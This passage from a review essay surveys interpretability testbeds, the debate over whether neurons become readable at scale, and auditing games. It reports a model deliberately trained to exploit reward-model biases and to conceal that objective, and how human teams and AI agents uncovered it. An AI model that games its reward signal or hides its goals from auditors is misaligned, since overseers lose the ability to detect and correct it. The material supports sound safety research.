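Rankings on the known circuit carry over badly to GPT-2 and Llama. Information flow routes, a method that looks for components whose outputs resemble other components' inputs, did as well on the known circuit as the inputs version of EAP-IG, which Mueller and colleagues rate best overall, but it did worse than random scores on Llama. Exact patching did excellently on GPT-2 but worse than random on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that it did poorly there because it is so slow that they gave it fewer examples, and because it tests connections one at a time and can miss what several do together.

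This is only one known network, and its circuit may be peculiar. A circuit can also reproduce a behaviour without being the mechanism that normally produces it, so the distance score isn't ground truth. Still, I would not pick a tool for Llama by its AUROC on a network like this one. Even the best method ranked a false connection above a true one about a fifth of the time, so its results are a poor basis for claiming that nothing important has been missed.

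MIB's other track tests whether a method can find where a model stores a particular variable. The best method learned directions from labelled examples of the variable. SAE features did no better than plain neurons. On easy science questions, for instance, this supervised method located the variable for Gemma 2's answer with 88% accuracy, averaged over layers, compared with 82% for neurons and 70% for SAE features.

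No method found a "carry the one" variable for addition in Gemma 2, and the methods found only faint signs of one in Llama. Perhaps the methods missed it, or perhaps these models add in some other way. Testing the methods on a network built to carry the one would help distinguish these explanations, because the variable would be known to exist and any method that didn't find it would have missed it.

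Later work has concentrated on the ordinary models. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition based on MIB in which three teams entered eight circuit-finding methods. Several matched or slightly beat the earlier distance scores. The published results include no scores for the new methods on the known circuit, so the competition shows progress in reproducing behaviour but not necessarily in finding true mechanisms.

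### Planted features without a program

Gupta and colleagues did not test SAEs on InterpBench because each network performs only one task and has too few features for an SAE to separate. SAEs can instead be tested on artificial activations with planted features and no underlying program, as Korznikov and colleagues did.

In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a larger and more realistic version, with 16,384 features in activations of 768 numbers. Some features are much more common than others, and some tend to occur together. About two thirds belong to hierarchies, where, for example, "golden retriever" can be active only when "dog" is. The SAEs had only 4,096 slots because real language models presumably also have more features than their SAEs have slots.

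The benchmark matches each slot with the feature it fits best and computes an F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses and equals 1 for a perfect match. The best kind of SAE, Matryoshka, reached about 0.88. Linear probes trained on labelled examples of the 4,096 most common features averaged 0.974, so the information was present in the linear form that SAEs assume, but the SAEs recovered it less well. Another kind, the matching pursuit SAE, reproduced the activations best but had poor features. When the researchers crowded the features into fewer dimensions, it reproduced the activations even better, but its features got worse.

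The best SAE differs between the two testbeds. Matryoshka scored best here but was one of the three kinds that did badly in Korznikov and colleagues' experiment. The testbeds used different artificial features and different scoring. An average over slots leaves out features that no slot represents, and with 4,096 slots for 16,384 features there must be many.

Researchers can also use planted features to check the measures that score SAEs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained 35 SAEs on the same artificial activations, so that their true quality was known, and checked whether standard quality measures agreed with it. Two measures that delete features and look at the effect on a classifier did badly, and one of them was negatively correlated with true quality at some settings. On a real language model, both scores could fall as an SAE received more training.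 Chanin recommends using neither. Automated labelling scores could not be checked this way, because artificial features have no meaning to put into words.

### What a pass and a failure are worth

The argument for all these testbeds is that a tool that cannot find a simple program in a small network is unlikely to work on a frontier model. Lindner and colleagues call success on compiled models a "minimum bar", and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call their benchmark a lower-bound test.

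These are easy tests, like the first of the two invented tests in the previous section. Passing one should only slightly raise the estimated probability that a tool scales, while failing one should lower it a lot.

A pass says so little because a small test leaves out most of what makes a large model hard:

- **Search.** ACDC can try connections one at a time in a six-layer network. In MIB, exact patching was already too slow for the models with 2 billion and 8 billion parameters.
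- **Crowding.** An InterpBench network has one job, and its other components are trained to stay out of the way. A language model does a great many things with the same components.
- **Strangeness.** Language models wrote most of the InterpBench programs, but they wrote them in a language designed to be readable. A large model is free to use methods nobody would think of, as the small network that did modular addition with Fourier transforms was.
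- **Concealment.** Nothing in these networks has been under pressure to evade the tools.

A failure is more informative than a success, unless the tool failed because of how the test network was built. That may partly explain why plain EAP failed, and an SAE could fail on an InterpBench network merely because the network has too few features. The SynthSAEBench result is harder to excuse because its features were linear by construction. Defenders of SAEs therefore can't blame it on features not being linear directions, as they sometimes do with other poor results.

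### A version that grows

Researchers could scale up this kind of test in two ways. They could put the same program into larger and larger networks, to see whether a tool still finds it when there is more to search through. Or they could give the program more steps and variables, to see whether the tool still works on more complicated mechanisms. The second comes closer to testing whether the tool scales with capability, since the first changes only the size of the network.

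Either version would need networks that do many other things, so that the program shares components with unrelated computations. Gupta and colleagues suggest putting many circuits into each network as a next step. The program would also have to be hard to distinguish from the rest of the network. If its weights were much larger, for example, a tool could find it by their size alone, without identifying what it computes. Researchers would then have to confirm, at every network size, that the network uses the planted program and has not learned a second way to get the answer.

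That last requirement probably takes the most compute. Strict training has to intervene on the components outside the circuit, and larger networks have more of them. Intervening on them one at a time isn't enough, because one idle component can take over when another is disturbed. For their later networks, Gupta and colleagues therefore swapped a random half of the outside components at once. Even the small networks in their main evaluation usually took one to eight hours each to train on a single GPU, and they don't report how training time would grow with network size.

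As far as I can tell, nobody has built either version. *The New Compiler Stack* (2026), a survey of language models and compilers, describes compiling programs into network weights as still limited in program scale and the variety of operations. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) still builds on Tracr and InterpBench. SynthSAEBench's artificial activations can grow to hundreds of thousands of features, but they contain no computation for a circuit-finding tool to discover.

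Writing programs by hand is becoming less of a bottleneck, since AI systems can write network weights directly. *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026) uses agents to do this without a compiler. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), frontier language models wrote the weights of small networks that play a game. One of these networks used only 815 of its 20,486 weights, and many of those 815 had values in the hundreds, so it is unnaturally tidy in the same way as Tracr's networks.

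Researchers have also put programs into much larger models. Divyansh Agrawal's Qwenputer is a computer compiled into the weights of a pretrained language model, and *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) builds on it. This work seems to be the closest anyone has come to putting a known program inside a realistic model, but I know of no case where researchers have used such a model to test interpretability tools. They would first have to train the program into the surrounding model, as InterpBench does, and then check that the program was still intact. For now, tests on large models use planted behaviours, where researchers know what the model will do but not which computation produces the behaviour.

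## Whether the parts of a network become easier to read as models grow

Researchers have tested whether a person or a language model can recognise or describe what one part of an ordinary network, usually a neuron, responds to, and whether this gets easier as models grow. These studies have no known correct answers to check the results against. Putting a known program into a series of ever larger models would provide them, but nobody has yet done this.

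### Olah's curve

The best-known optimistic guess comes from Chris Olah, a pioneer of studying individual neurons in vision models and later a co-founder of Anthropic. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, a 2019 essay by Evan Hubinger, describes how Olah expects interpretability to change with capability. In his view, very simple models are easy to interpret because they do so little. Somewhat better models are hard to interpret because they have half-learned many concepts and lack the capacity to express them cleanly, a stage known as the valley of confused abstractions. Models become easier to interpret again as they approach human ability, because they now have crisp concepts that people share. Beyond human ability, they become harder to interpret as they come to rely on concepts that people lack.

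The predicted decline at high capability matters most for safety. If it is real, interpretability tools work best in a middle range, where a model is good enough to have clear concepts but not so good that its concepts are unlike ours. Success on current models might then mean only that they are near the peak. Whether the decline happens depends largely on whether models keep converging on human concepts as they improve, which nobody can check on models that don't exist yet.

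A curve that falls, rises and falls again is also hard to refute, because any increase in readability can be explained as models leaving the valley, and any decrease as models entering it or passing the peak. The conjecture is testable only if someone says beforehand where on the curve a set of models lies. Even then, a single position may not fit a whole model, because a model can be far better than people at one task and worse at another, so different parts of the same network might belong at different points.

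### Image models, judged by people and then by machine

In 2023 Roland Zimmermann, Thomas Klein and Wieland Brendel ran a psychology experiment on this question, published as *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. They tested 767 units (neurons or their equivalents) from nine image models. For each unit, participants saw one set of images that activated it very strongly and another that activated it very weakly. They then saw two new images and had to pick the one that would activate the unit strongly. Someone guessing would be right 50% of the time. Participants didn't have to name what a unit detected, so it could count as readable even if nobody could.

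The researchers collected more than 120,000 responses and found no effect of scale, measured by either model size or amount of training data. No newer model was easier to read than GoogLeNet, from 2014, and some of the newest seemed harder. Scores also fell when the new images activated the units less extremely.

The large number of responses makes each model's score quite precise, but the evidence for a trend across models is weaker, because there were only nine models and they differed in architecture and training method as well as in scale.

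In 2024, Zimmermann and Brendel, with David Klindt, automated the task so that they could test more models. Their program uses a model of how similar images look to people to compare each new image with the two reference sets, then picks the image that better fits the strongly activating set. They confirmed that the program's scores tracked human performance, including in a new experiment with people, and then ran it on more than 70 million units in 835 models. Models that classified images more accurately had units that were less readable on average. Readability also fell as accuracy rose within training runs.

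This result is closer to a measurement of capability than of size, and it counts against the optimistic view. Optimists have two replies. One is that the score depends on visual similarity. A unit that detects "things you would find in a hardware shop" may be coherent and still score badly, because a hammer and a tin of paint look nothing alike. If better models have more such units, the score will fall even though the units are no less coherent. The other reply is that GoogLeNet was already close to human accuracy on the standard image test, so most later models could lie past the peak of Olah's curve. That fits the data, but so would several other after-the-fact explanations.

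### Language models up to 2024

In 2023, a team at OpenAI made the first large attempt to label the neurons of a language model. The team had GPT-4 write a short explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, and scored each explanation by how well GPT-4 could predict the neuron's activity from it. The explanations captured more than half of the variation in activity for only 5,203 neurons (1.7%), according to the Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*. The OpenAI team also reported that the method worked worse on larger models, possibly because their later layers were harder to explain.

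Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested in 2023 whether circuit analysis would work on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. They studied how it answers multiple-choice questions, particularly how it gets from the right answer to the letter that labels it. Standard techniques still worked at that size for finding a small set of attention heads and MLPs that produced the letter, but the researchers could only partly explain what those heads represented. Some heads seemed to track a position in a list, such as "the second option", but when the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, that account explained only part of what the heads did.

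By 2024 much of the field had given up on single neurons and moved to SAEs. In May of that year Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread described SAEs trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, then a mid-sized commercial model. The largest SAE had 34 million features. Many of the features had convincing labels, but coverage was incomplete. Claude could list all the boroughs of London, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. The researchers showed that they could extract readable features from a large model, but they did not measure whether a larger model gave cleaner ones.

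### "Neural Networks Are Already Clean"

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published on 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata argues that the move away from neurons was a mistake. Cammarata started the GPT-2 labelling project at OpenAI and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire. He proposes that most neurons in modern models have one main job, and that researchers missed this because of poor tools and badly designed early networks. He calls the essay a working hypothesis.

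Cammarata's first evidence comes from InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet. It contains the field's most famous polysemantic neuron, which responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. When Cammarata looked at the images again, he saw that they share a V shape. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and that round shapes suppress it. In a revision of 30 October, he clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is what they have in common.

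Cammarata also withdrew one of his own interpretations. In 2019, he and Olah found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons. They took this as superposition, with the network storing "car" as a combination that later neurons could read back out. He now reports that no later neuron reads that combination and that he knows of no other published circuit of the same kind.

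Next he retrained the network with newer architectural components, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost no neuron in the original's last layer had made sense, but he judged 99 to 100% of that layer easy to interpret in the retrained network. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly readable. The small ones had general neurons, such as one for cars of every kind, while the large ones had separate neurons for particular kinds of car.

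This last experiment led to his claim that larger models have narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise. He adds that in a large network, each neuron that researchers understand limits what its neighbours could be doing, as in a crossword. But his image models were readable at every size, and a change in architecture made an unreadable layer readable. That complicates every comparison between models of different sizes, since they usually differ in architecture too. The effect of architecture is also hard to reconcile with the results of Zimmermann and colleagues, who found newer architectures no more readable than GoogLeNet, and sometimes less. However, the two measurements are quite different, because Zimmermann's participants had a few images and no training, while Cammarata had years of experience and could run any experiment he liked.

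For language models he gives these figures:

- In GPT-2 XL, about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.
- In Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, he estimates that about nine in ten neuron "poles" do a single main job, though many of these also respond to a few closely connected things. About 7% do two jobs that are related, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. (A neuron in a model like this can output strongly negative as well as strongly positive numbers, and each side is a pole.)
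- Models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, give similar results, though the essay has no detailed figures for them.

He attributes much of what still looks polysemantic to *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron comes to respond to new things during training, each related to the one before. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", later also to "diy", and eventually to the full phrase "do it yourself", in which those two letters are never adjacent. Someone who saw only the finished neuron could mistake "iy" and "do it yourself" for unrelated concepts. The superposition hypothesis, by contrast, holds that a network puts two things in one neuron because they seldom occur together, so their history would not connect them.

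In another case, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes on the blog thezvi, a neuron in a frontier model responded to "pr", to strings of apparently random characters in web addresses, and to some Bengali. Cammarata thought he had finally found a neuron that responded to an arbitrary mixture of inputs, until he decoded the addresses and found that they contained "pr" words.

### How well the labels predict

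*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper that the essay promised, appeared on 10 November. It studied the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model with about 35 billion parameters. The essay had said that the paper would cover Kimi K3 in more detail, but the paper's headline results all come from the much smaller Qwen model. There is therefore far less evidence for the claim about models with trillions of parameters.

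The evidence from the Qwen model is much better than the essay's. Tigges and colleagues first switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations each time the model processed text, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. This supports a point Cammarata relies on heavily, that the strong activations largely determine the model's predictions and an interpreter can mostly ignore the weak ones.

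They then traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped these patterns into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. They concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and the researchers tested the descriptions in three ways. A language model given only the description could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. It could simulate the neuron's strong activations well enough to undo 73% as much of the damage from removing the neuron as the best possible simulation would. It could also write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a 10-billion-token collection.

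The 95% is less impressive than it sounds, partly because random text is an easy comparison. A judge who knows only that a neuron has something to do with ships can reject most of it. Strong activations are also rare. Suppose, hypothetically, that a neuron is strongly active in one of every 1,000 passages, and that the judge is right 95% of the time about both kinds of passage. In 100,000 passages, the judge would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 4,995, so the neuron would be strongly active in fewer than 2% of the passages it flagged. The simulation score is lower, but it is harder to dismiss because it requires getting the activity roughly right for each token.

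Some support has come from outside Goodfire. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already found that a model's computation can be described with about as few neurons as SAE features. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" to the output both for questions about a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and for questions about who wrote the fourth Gospel (John the Evangelist). The neuron looks polysemantic if one considers only what activates it, and an automated description of those activations doesn't mention the name.

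Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contribute two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This figure does not count neurons that contribute one concept in one context and an unrelated concept in another.

### What counts as one meaning

The strongest praise for the essay came from people at OpenAI, one of whom thought it might be remembered as a major moment in scientific history. OpenAI had been discussing acquiring Goodfire or partnering with it, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. Many interpretability researchers were less enthusiastic. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability work at Google DeepMind, found the essay interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Nanda objected that the essay's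 definition of a neuron with one meaning is too loose, and that several of its examples still look polysemantic.

A loose definition could produce a high figure. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a sympathetic essay on Cammarata's work, imagines a neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and warships. The list seems random until one notices that Italy produces all of them. The example shows how a person might overlook a real concept, but it shows equally well how someone clever enough could find a concept in almost any list.

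Cammarata writes that the share of neurons with one job depends on whether weak activations count and on how broadly one defines a single job. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Counting only strong activations, he estimates that closer to 97% of neurons in the small samples he has studied closely are not arbitrary mixtures. He included a single figure partly because early readers felt lost without one. He now thinks that whether a neuron has one meaning is "almost the wrong question", because its effect on the rest of the network matters more.

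That is a reasonable view, but it makes the figures poor evidence about scale. Different counting rules give very different results. *NeuronScope* (2026), for instance, uses several AI agents to break a neuron's behaviour into separate conditions and group them by meaning. Before its final refinement step, it found about five groups per neuron in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B.

| Result | Model | What the researchers counted |
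|---|---|---|
| 1.7% readable | GPT-2 XL | Neurons whose explanation predicts over half the variation in activity |
| About 70% | GPT-2 XL | Neurons with one main meaning |
| About 90% | Qwen3-32B | Poles with one main job, offshoots allowed |
| About 5 meanings each | Llama 3.1 8B, one layer | Groups of conditions that activate a neuron |

As Mowshowitz points out, the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. The first two rows concern the same model, so the difference between them must come from the tools and the standard, not scale. The second and third rows look more like a trend, with the newer and larger model ahead by 20 points. Sampling error for 500 neurons is only about 4 points either way, too small to explain the gap. But the third row counts each neuron's positive and negative poles separately. A neuron with one meaning on its positive side and an unrelated one on its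 negative side would count as two clean poles, while a stricter count would call it one polysemantic neuron. The two models also differ in architecture and training data.

In November, Goodfire announced a method for training models using signals from inside them. It expects larger models to have cleaner internal representations, but has tested the method only on models about 1/300th the size of frontier systems, according to Booth's *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*.

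Nanda's other objection is that even a correct label for every neuron would not guarantee a complete picture of the model. In the example reported by the Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects might form part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with one for socks. GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons make about 47 billion pairs, and a plan could involve more than two neurons. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, each with two poles, so the 2 to 4% not yet understood also amounts to between 65,000 and 130,000 poles.

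The labels can still be useful, and may be good enough for someone deciding what to investigate further. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons chosen by their labels detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, though usually less well than a classifier trained on examples.

### A blind test of the labels

People should find it much easier to agree on whether a description predicted a neuron's response to new text than on whether a list of texts shows one concept. If the imaginary neuron above really detects Italian products, it should also respond to grappa and Murano glass, but not to a German sports car.

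Such a test would begin with a random sample of neurons, fixed in advance. A human or AI labeller reads some of the texts that activate each neuron and writes one description of what activates it. The description has a strict word limit, because a long enough description can list several meanings. A judge who has seen none of those texts then uses the description to predict how active the neuron will be on new ones. The new texts should include some that activate the neuron strongly, some that activate it weakly, and some that share a topic with the activating texts but leave it inactive.

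The most useful addition would be decoys. The researchers could make each one by merging the activating texts of two unrelated neurons and presenting them as one neuron's. Neither the labeller nor the judge would know which neurons were real. If labellers said that decoys had one main meaning nearly as often as real neurons did, the standard would be too loose, and the 70% and 90% figures would mean little. If they rejected most decoys and accepted most real neurons, and the accepted descriptions predicted well on near misses, Nanda's first objection would largely fail.

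Tigges and colleagues already evaluate descriptions by using them to make predictions, and they test whether neurons are more readable than random directions in the same model. A network with random layers would be a further check, since Heap and colleagues found that features in such networks can also get good labels.

To measure the effect of scale, researchers would have to run the whole test on several models from one family, with the same labeller and the same word limit. If Cammarata is right, the scores should hold steady or rise and the descriptions should get more specific. If the scores fell, researchers could repeat the test with a better labeller to see whether the labels still meet the growing-effort standard. No version of the test would address the case of the pointed objects and the socks, because the test examines neurons one at a time.

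### From a few sizes to a forecast

Suppose someone ran such a test at several sizes and wanted to predict the score of a model that nobody has trained yet. The usual approach is to fit a scaling law,

m(C) = e ± A·C^(−β),

where m is the score, C is the computing power used in training, and e is the level that the score approaches as C grows. A is the distance from that level at C = 1, and β controls how quickly the distance shrinks. The sign is minus for a score that rises towards e and plus for one that falls towards it.

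Three hypothetical models, each trained with ten times the compute of the one before (C = 1, 10 and 100), score 0.60, 0.75 and 0.825. The score rises by 0.15 and then by 0.075, so each tenfold increase in compute halves the gain, which makes 10^(−β) equal to ½ and β about 0.30. If the gains keep halving, they will add up to another 0.075. The scores therefore approach a limit, e, of 0.90, and A, the gap between e and the first score, is 0.30. The law predicts 0.8625 for the next model.

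A curve with three adjustable numbers can always fit three points, so the good fit is not evidence for the curve until a fourth model confirms its prediction. The estimate of e also depends heavily on small changes in the third score. If that score had been 0.84, which is 0.015 higher, e would be 0.975 and nearly everything would eventually become readable. If it had been 0.81, e would be 0.85 and 15% of the score would be permanently out of reach. Measurement error alone could easily shift the third score by this much.

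A worse problem is that this formula can only rise or fall towards a limit, so it cannot represent Olah's curve, in which readability peaks near human ability and then declines. If that curve is right, a law fitted to models below the peak will wrongly forecast steady improvement beyond it.

Guide Labs, a company that builds language models designed to be interpretable, has fitted laws of this form to readability scores from its own models. The scores are for a module that the company builds into each model and trains to represent recognisable concepts. They can show whether the module stays readable as the company trains larger models, which would matter a good deal if other developers adopted the design. They are not evidence that neurons in Claude or Qwen, which nobody trained to be readable, become easier to read as those models grow.

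## One model with a hidden objective, audited by people and then by AI agents

A network could have a sensible label on every neuron and still pursue an objective nobody has noticed. In an *auditing game*, one group plants such an objective in a model, and investigators who do not know what it is try to find it. Since 2025, researchers have run this game repeatedly on the same model, first with human investigators and later with AI agents. Reusing the model makes it easier to see whether the investigators' tools are improving.

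### The rules Hubinger proposed

The game began with image models at OpenAI. According to Hubinger's 2019 essay *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, one researcher would alter a network, for instance to make it classify any image containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. A colleague then had to work out the change using only interpretability tools. The aim was to develop tools that find problems reliably.

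In 2021 Hubinger proposed a version for language models in *Automating Auditing*. A judge specifies how the model should behave, and an attacker alters a model so that it violates the specification in a way an auditor will probably miss. The auditor then has to describe what is wrong. The auditor may examine the model's internals and run it on any input, but can't see its training data or the original model. Hubinger deliberately allowed ordinary testing so that interpretability tools would have to add something beyond it.

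An auditor has to find whatever the attacker chose to hide, which is closer to what safety requires than letting researchers pick topics their tools explain well. Hubinger's more ambitious step was to replace the human auditor with a language model. He expected the first automated auditors to be much worse than people, but thought even failure would be useful because it would identify a kind of attack that no available auditor could catch.

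### A model that exploits its grader

Hubinger later helped lead the best-known game of this kind, run by Anthropic and described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025).

People can't rate every answer a chatbot gives during training, so developers train a second network, the *reward model*, to imitate human ratings. They then train the chatbot to get high scores from it. Reward models make mistakes, and a chatbot that knew about them could earn high scores with answers that users don't want. The planted flaw is a drive to exploit these mistakes, an objective that Marks and colleagues call reward-model sycophancy. They gave it to their model in three stages.

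1. **Belief.** They invented 52 errors, or biases, that reward models might have. A language model wrote documents presenting the biases as fact, and the researchers trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, on those documents. In one, a food blogger explains that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, even where chocolate doesn't belong. Other documents describe a preference for unconventional variable names in Python code or a dislike of advice to see a doctor. Many cite a fictional study from the University of Oxford.
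2. **Behaviour.** They trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases, first by imitating examples and then by reinforcement learning against a simulated reward model that had those 47 biases. They removed any examples to imitate in which the other five could have applied.
3. **Concealment.** At first the model sometimes admitted what it was doing. So one of the 47 biases was that reward models give extremely low scores to such admissions, and the reinforcement learning included attempts to make the model confess.

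The other five biases were used to test whether the model had learned more than 47 separate habits, one for each bias it was rewarded for acting on. It had read about these five but had never been rewarded for acting on them. As training on the 47 went on, it increasingly acted on the other five too.

Another test used biases absent from the model's training. The researchers gave the model several news articles, one of which reported a newly discovered bias, such as a preference for code blocks, and asked about a different article. The model adopted the new bias more often when the article attributed it to reward models than to other groups, such as mathematicians. Versions not trained on the planted documents showed much less of this behaviour. Since nothing else connects the 52 behaviours, the best explanation is that the model does whatever it believes reward models rate highly.

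This is unusually good ground truth for a language model, though, as with other planted behaviours, it does not include the computation.

### Four teams

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained. Three received its weights and a sample of its training data, which included 4.5 million passages of text, about 450 of them planted documents, and roughly 80,000 chat examples. The fourth team, from outside Anthropic, could only query the model.

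To win, a team had to attribute the model's behaviour to its knowledge of reward-model biases and list more than 90% of them. Once a team knew about the biases, it could easily get the list, so Marks and colleagues measured how long each team took to discover that the biases existed.

| Team | Access | Route to the biases | Hours elapsed | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and data, SAEs allowed | An SAE feature | 1.5 | 1.5 |
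| 2 | Weights and data, SAEs allowed | Odd behaviours, then an SAE feature | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and data, no SAEs | Hints from the model, then a keyword search | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Queries only | Never found them | 14+ | 70+ |

One researcher in New York solved the audit for Team 1 before most of the team, who were in California, had woken up. The researcher gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and went through the SAE features that were active on it. After checking almost 200 features, the researcher found one that was most active on the planted documents. The organisers then formed Team 2 from everyone who hadn't seen the solution.

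Team 2 started by chatting with the model and listing its odd behaviours. It found an SAE feature that was active when the model abruptly changed the subject, for example to recommend a film, and then examined similar features. One of these led the team to chat examples in which the organisers had accidentally left labels for hidden reasoning. The team used the labels to get the model to reveal more. Finally, it put the behaviours it had found into a single prompt, and the eighth most active feature on that prompt led the team to the documents.

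Team 3 had the model's weights but never used them. It wrote the opening of the model's answer as a private reminder of what not to mention, then let the model continue. The organisers had trained the model to resist this trick, but 11% of its continuations of one such opening still mentioned reward models or the training that uses them. Some also mentioned an Oxford study. The team was about to search the data for these terms when it found the documents by accident. The language model that wrote them often named its characters Carlos Mendoza, and the team had searched for that name.

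Team 4 spent the most time and found fewer than 15% of the behaviours. It came close at times, for instance when the model rated its own sycophancy at 8.5 out of 10. The model will describe the Oxford study and list all 52 biases if someone asks about the study by name, so in principle a single question would have been enough, but nobody on the team knew the study existed.

The most informative comparison is between Teams 3 and 4, neither of which used the model's internals. Team 3 had the training data and found the hidden objective in 10 researcher-hours, while Team 4 did not have the data and failed after more than 70. There was only one team of each kind, and their members had different backgrounds, but the result suggests that access to the data mattered more than access to the weights.

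### What the SAEs added

Team 1's quick win is weaker evidence for SAEs than it first seemed, because Marks and colleagues also found a planted document without using an SAE. They used a small, freely available language model to rank the training documents by how close they were in meaning to the researcher's sentence, and a planted document came 20th. This search did not use the model under audit, so it cannot have revealed anything hidden in that model. Both the sentence and the planted documents are about AI systems misbehaving, so the SAE may only have matched the topic.

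SAEs did better when the starting point was an example of the odd behaviour. Anthropic's summary of the research, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), describes an omelette recipe to which the model added chocolate. Searching the training data for similar text turns up only more recipes, but the SAE features active while the model writes the recipe include some for reward-model biases.

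Two such features were also active on more than 90% of the markers that open the assistant's turn, before the model had written anything. Only 83 of the SAE's million features were active that often, few enough for an auditor to read through easily. Changing the bias features' activity changed the model's behaviour, but for some biases, strengthening a feature made the behaviour less likely, and the researchers could not explain why.

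These follow-up experiments were not blind, because the researchers knew which features they hoped to find. They thought to check the opening marker only after noticing a bias feature there. The SAE's training data also included the planted documents, and auditors used those documents to recognise the bias features. So the SAE method, like the keyword search, relied on documents that describe the biases in plain words. Such documents might not exist for a real model that developed a bad objective.

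### Agents play the same game

Four teams are too few to compare tools, and people can't repeat the audit once they have learned the answer. Researchers can run an AI agent on it as many times as they like, because the agent can start each run without knowing the answer.

In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic presented three AI agents. One builds behavioural tests. Another holds hundreds of conversations in parallel to look for worrying behaviour, and it found 7 of 10 behaviours planted in test models. The third, the *investigator agent*, carries out a whole audit with the tools it is given. It can chat with the target model, search its training data and use interpretability tools.

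The investigator found the reward-model objective in 13% of its runs. It often fixated on an early hypothesis. Pooling the findings of many separate runs raised the success rate to 42%. Just four independent runs would include at least one correct answer 43% of the time (1 − 0.87⁴), so the pooled rate suggests that the agents also had trouble recognising the right answer among the wrong ones.

A transcript that Anthropic published illustrates the difficulty. In its final report, the agent correctly traced the problem to the fictional Oxford study and counted more than 630 references to such research. It then concluded that the model's training had included fabricated material on virtually every area of human knowledge, including history, but the planted documents were about reward models. A developer who didn't already know the answer would have had to work out which conclusion was right.

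Bricken and colleagues also ran a control, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) discuss in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the target model, including the planted documents. They failed with an SAE trained on data that lacked those documents, even though the target model and what it had learned about the biases were unchanged.

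One explanation is that an SAE learns features only for concepts that are common enough in its training data. That would fit the experiment by Korznikov and colleagues in which SAEs missed most of the rarer artificial features. Another is that the SAE worked mainly as a way to search for incriminating documents, so it had nothing to find without them. Either way, the control is strong evidence against the idea that SAEs had let auditors read the objective out of the model itself.

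### The open-source copy

Outsiders could not repeat any of this on Anthropic's own model, so in December 2025 Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues released a version that anyone could use, described in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. They trained Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, on the same planted documents. They replaced reinforcement learning with a simpler method that trains the model on pairs of answers to prefer the one that exploits more biases. Like the original, the model also exploited biases held out of this training.

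The Llama version also revealed its hidden objective less often than Anthropic's original model. Having a model complete a third-person text about an assistant that behaves strangely can get around concealment training. This method revealed the biases in 11.4% of samples from Anthropic's model but almost never worked on the Llama version. An automated interrogator also almost never got the Llama version to reveal the objective, even when the interrogator was given it. The two models differ in training as well as size, so this comparison can't show that scale caused the difference.

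Sheshadri and colleagues then tried an SAE trained on the ordinary Llama model, without the planted documents. They looked at the 20 features most active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn. One of these was also active on the planted documents and wherever the model exploited a bias, for example by quoting a country's population or recommending a film.

This may not be a counterexample to the agents' failure. In the ordinary Llama model, the same feature responds mainly to chemistry and other technical text, including some about machine learning. An auditor who had never heard of the 52 biases might well label it "technical content" and not investigate further. Sheshadri and colleagues did not run a blind game and say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped anyone find the objective.

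### How a natural language autoencoder works

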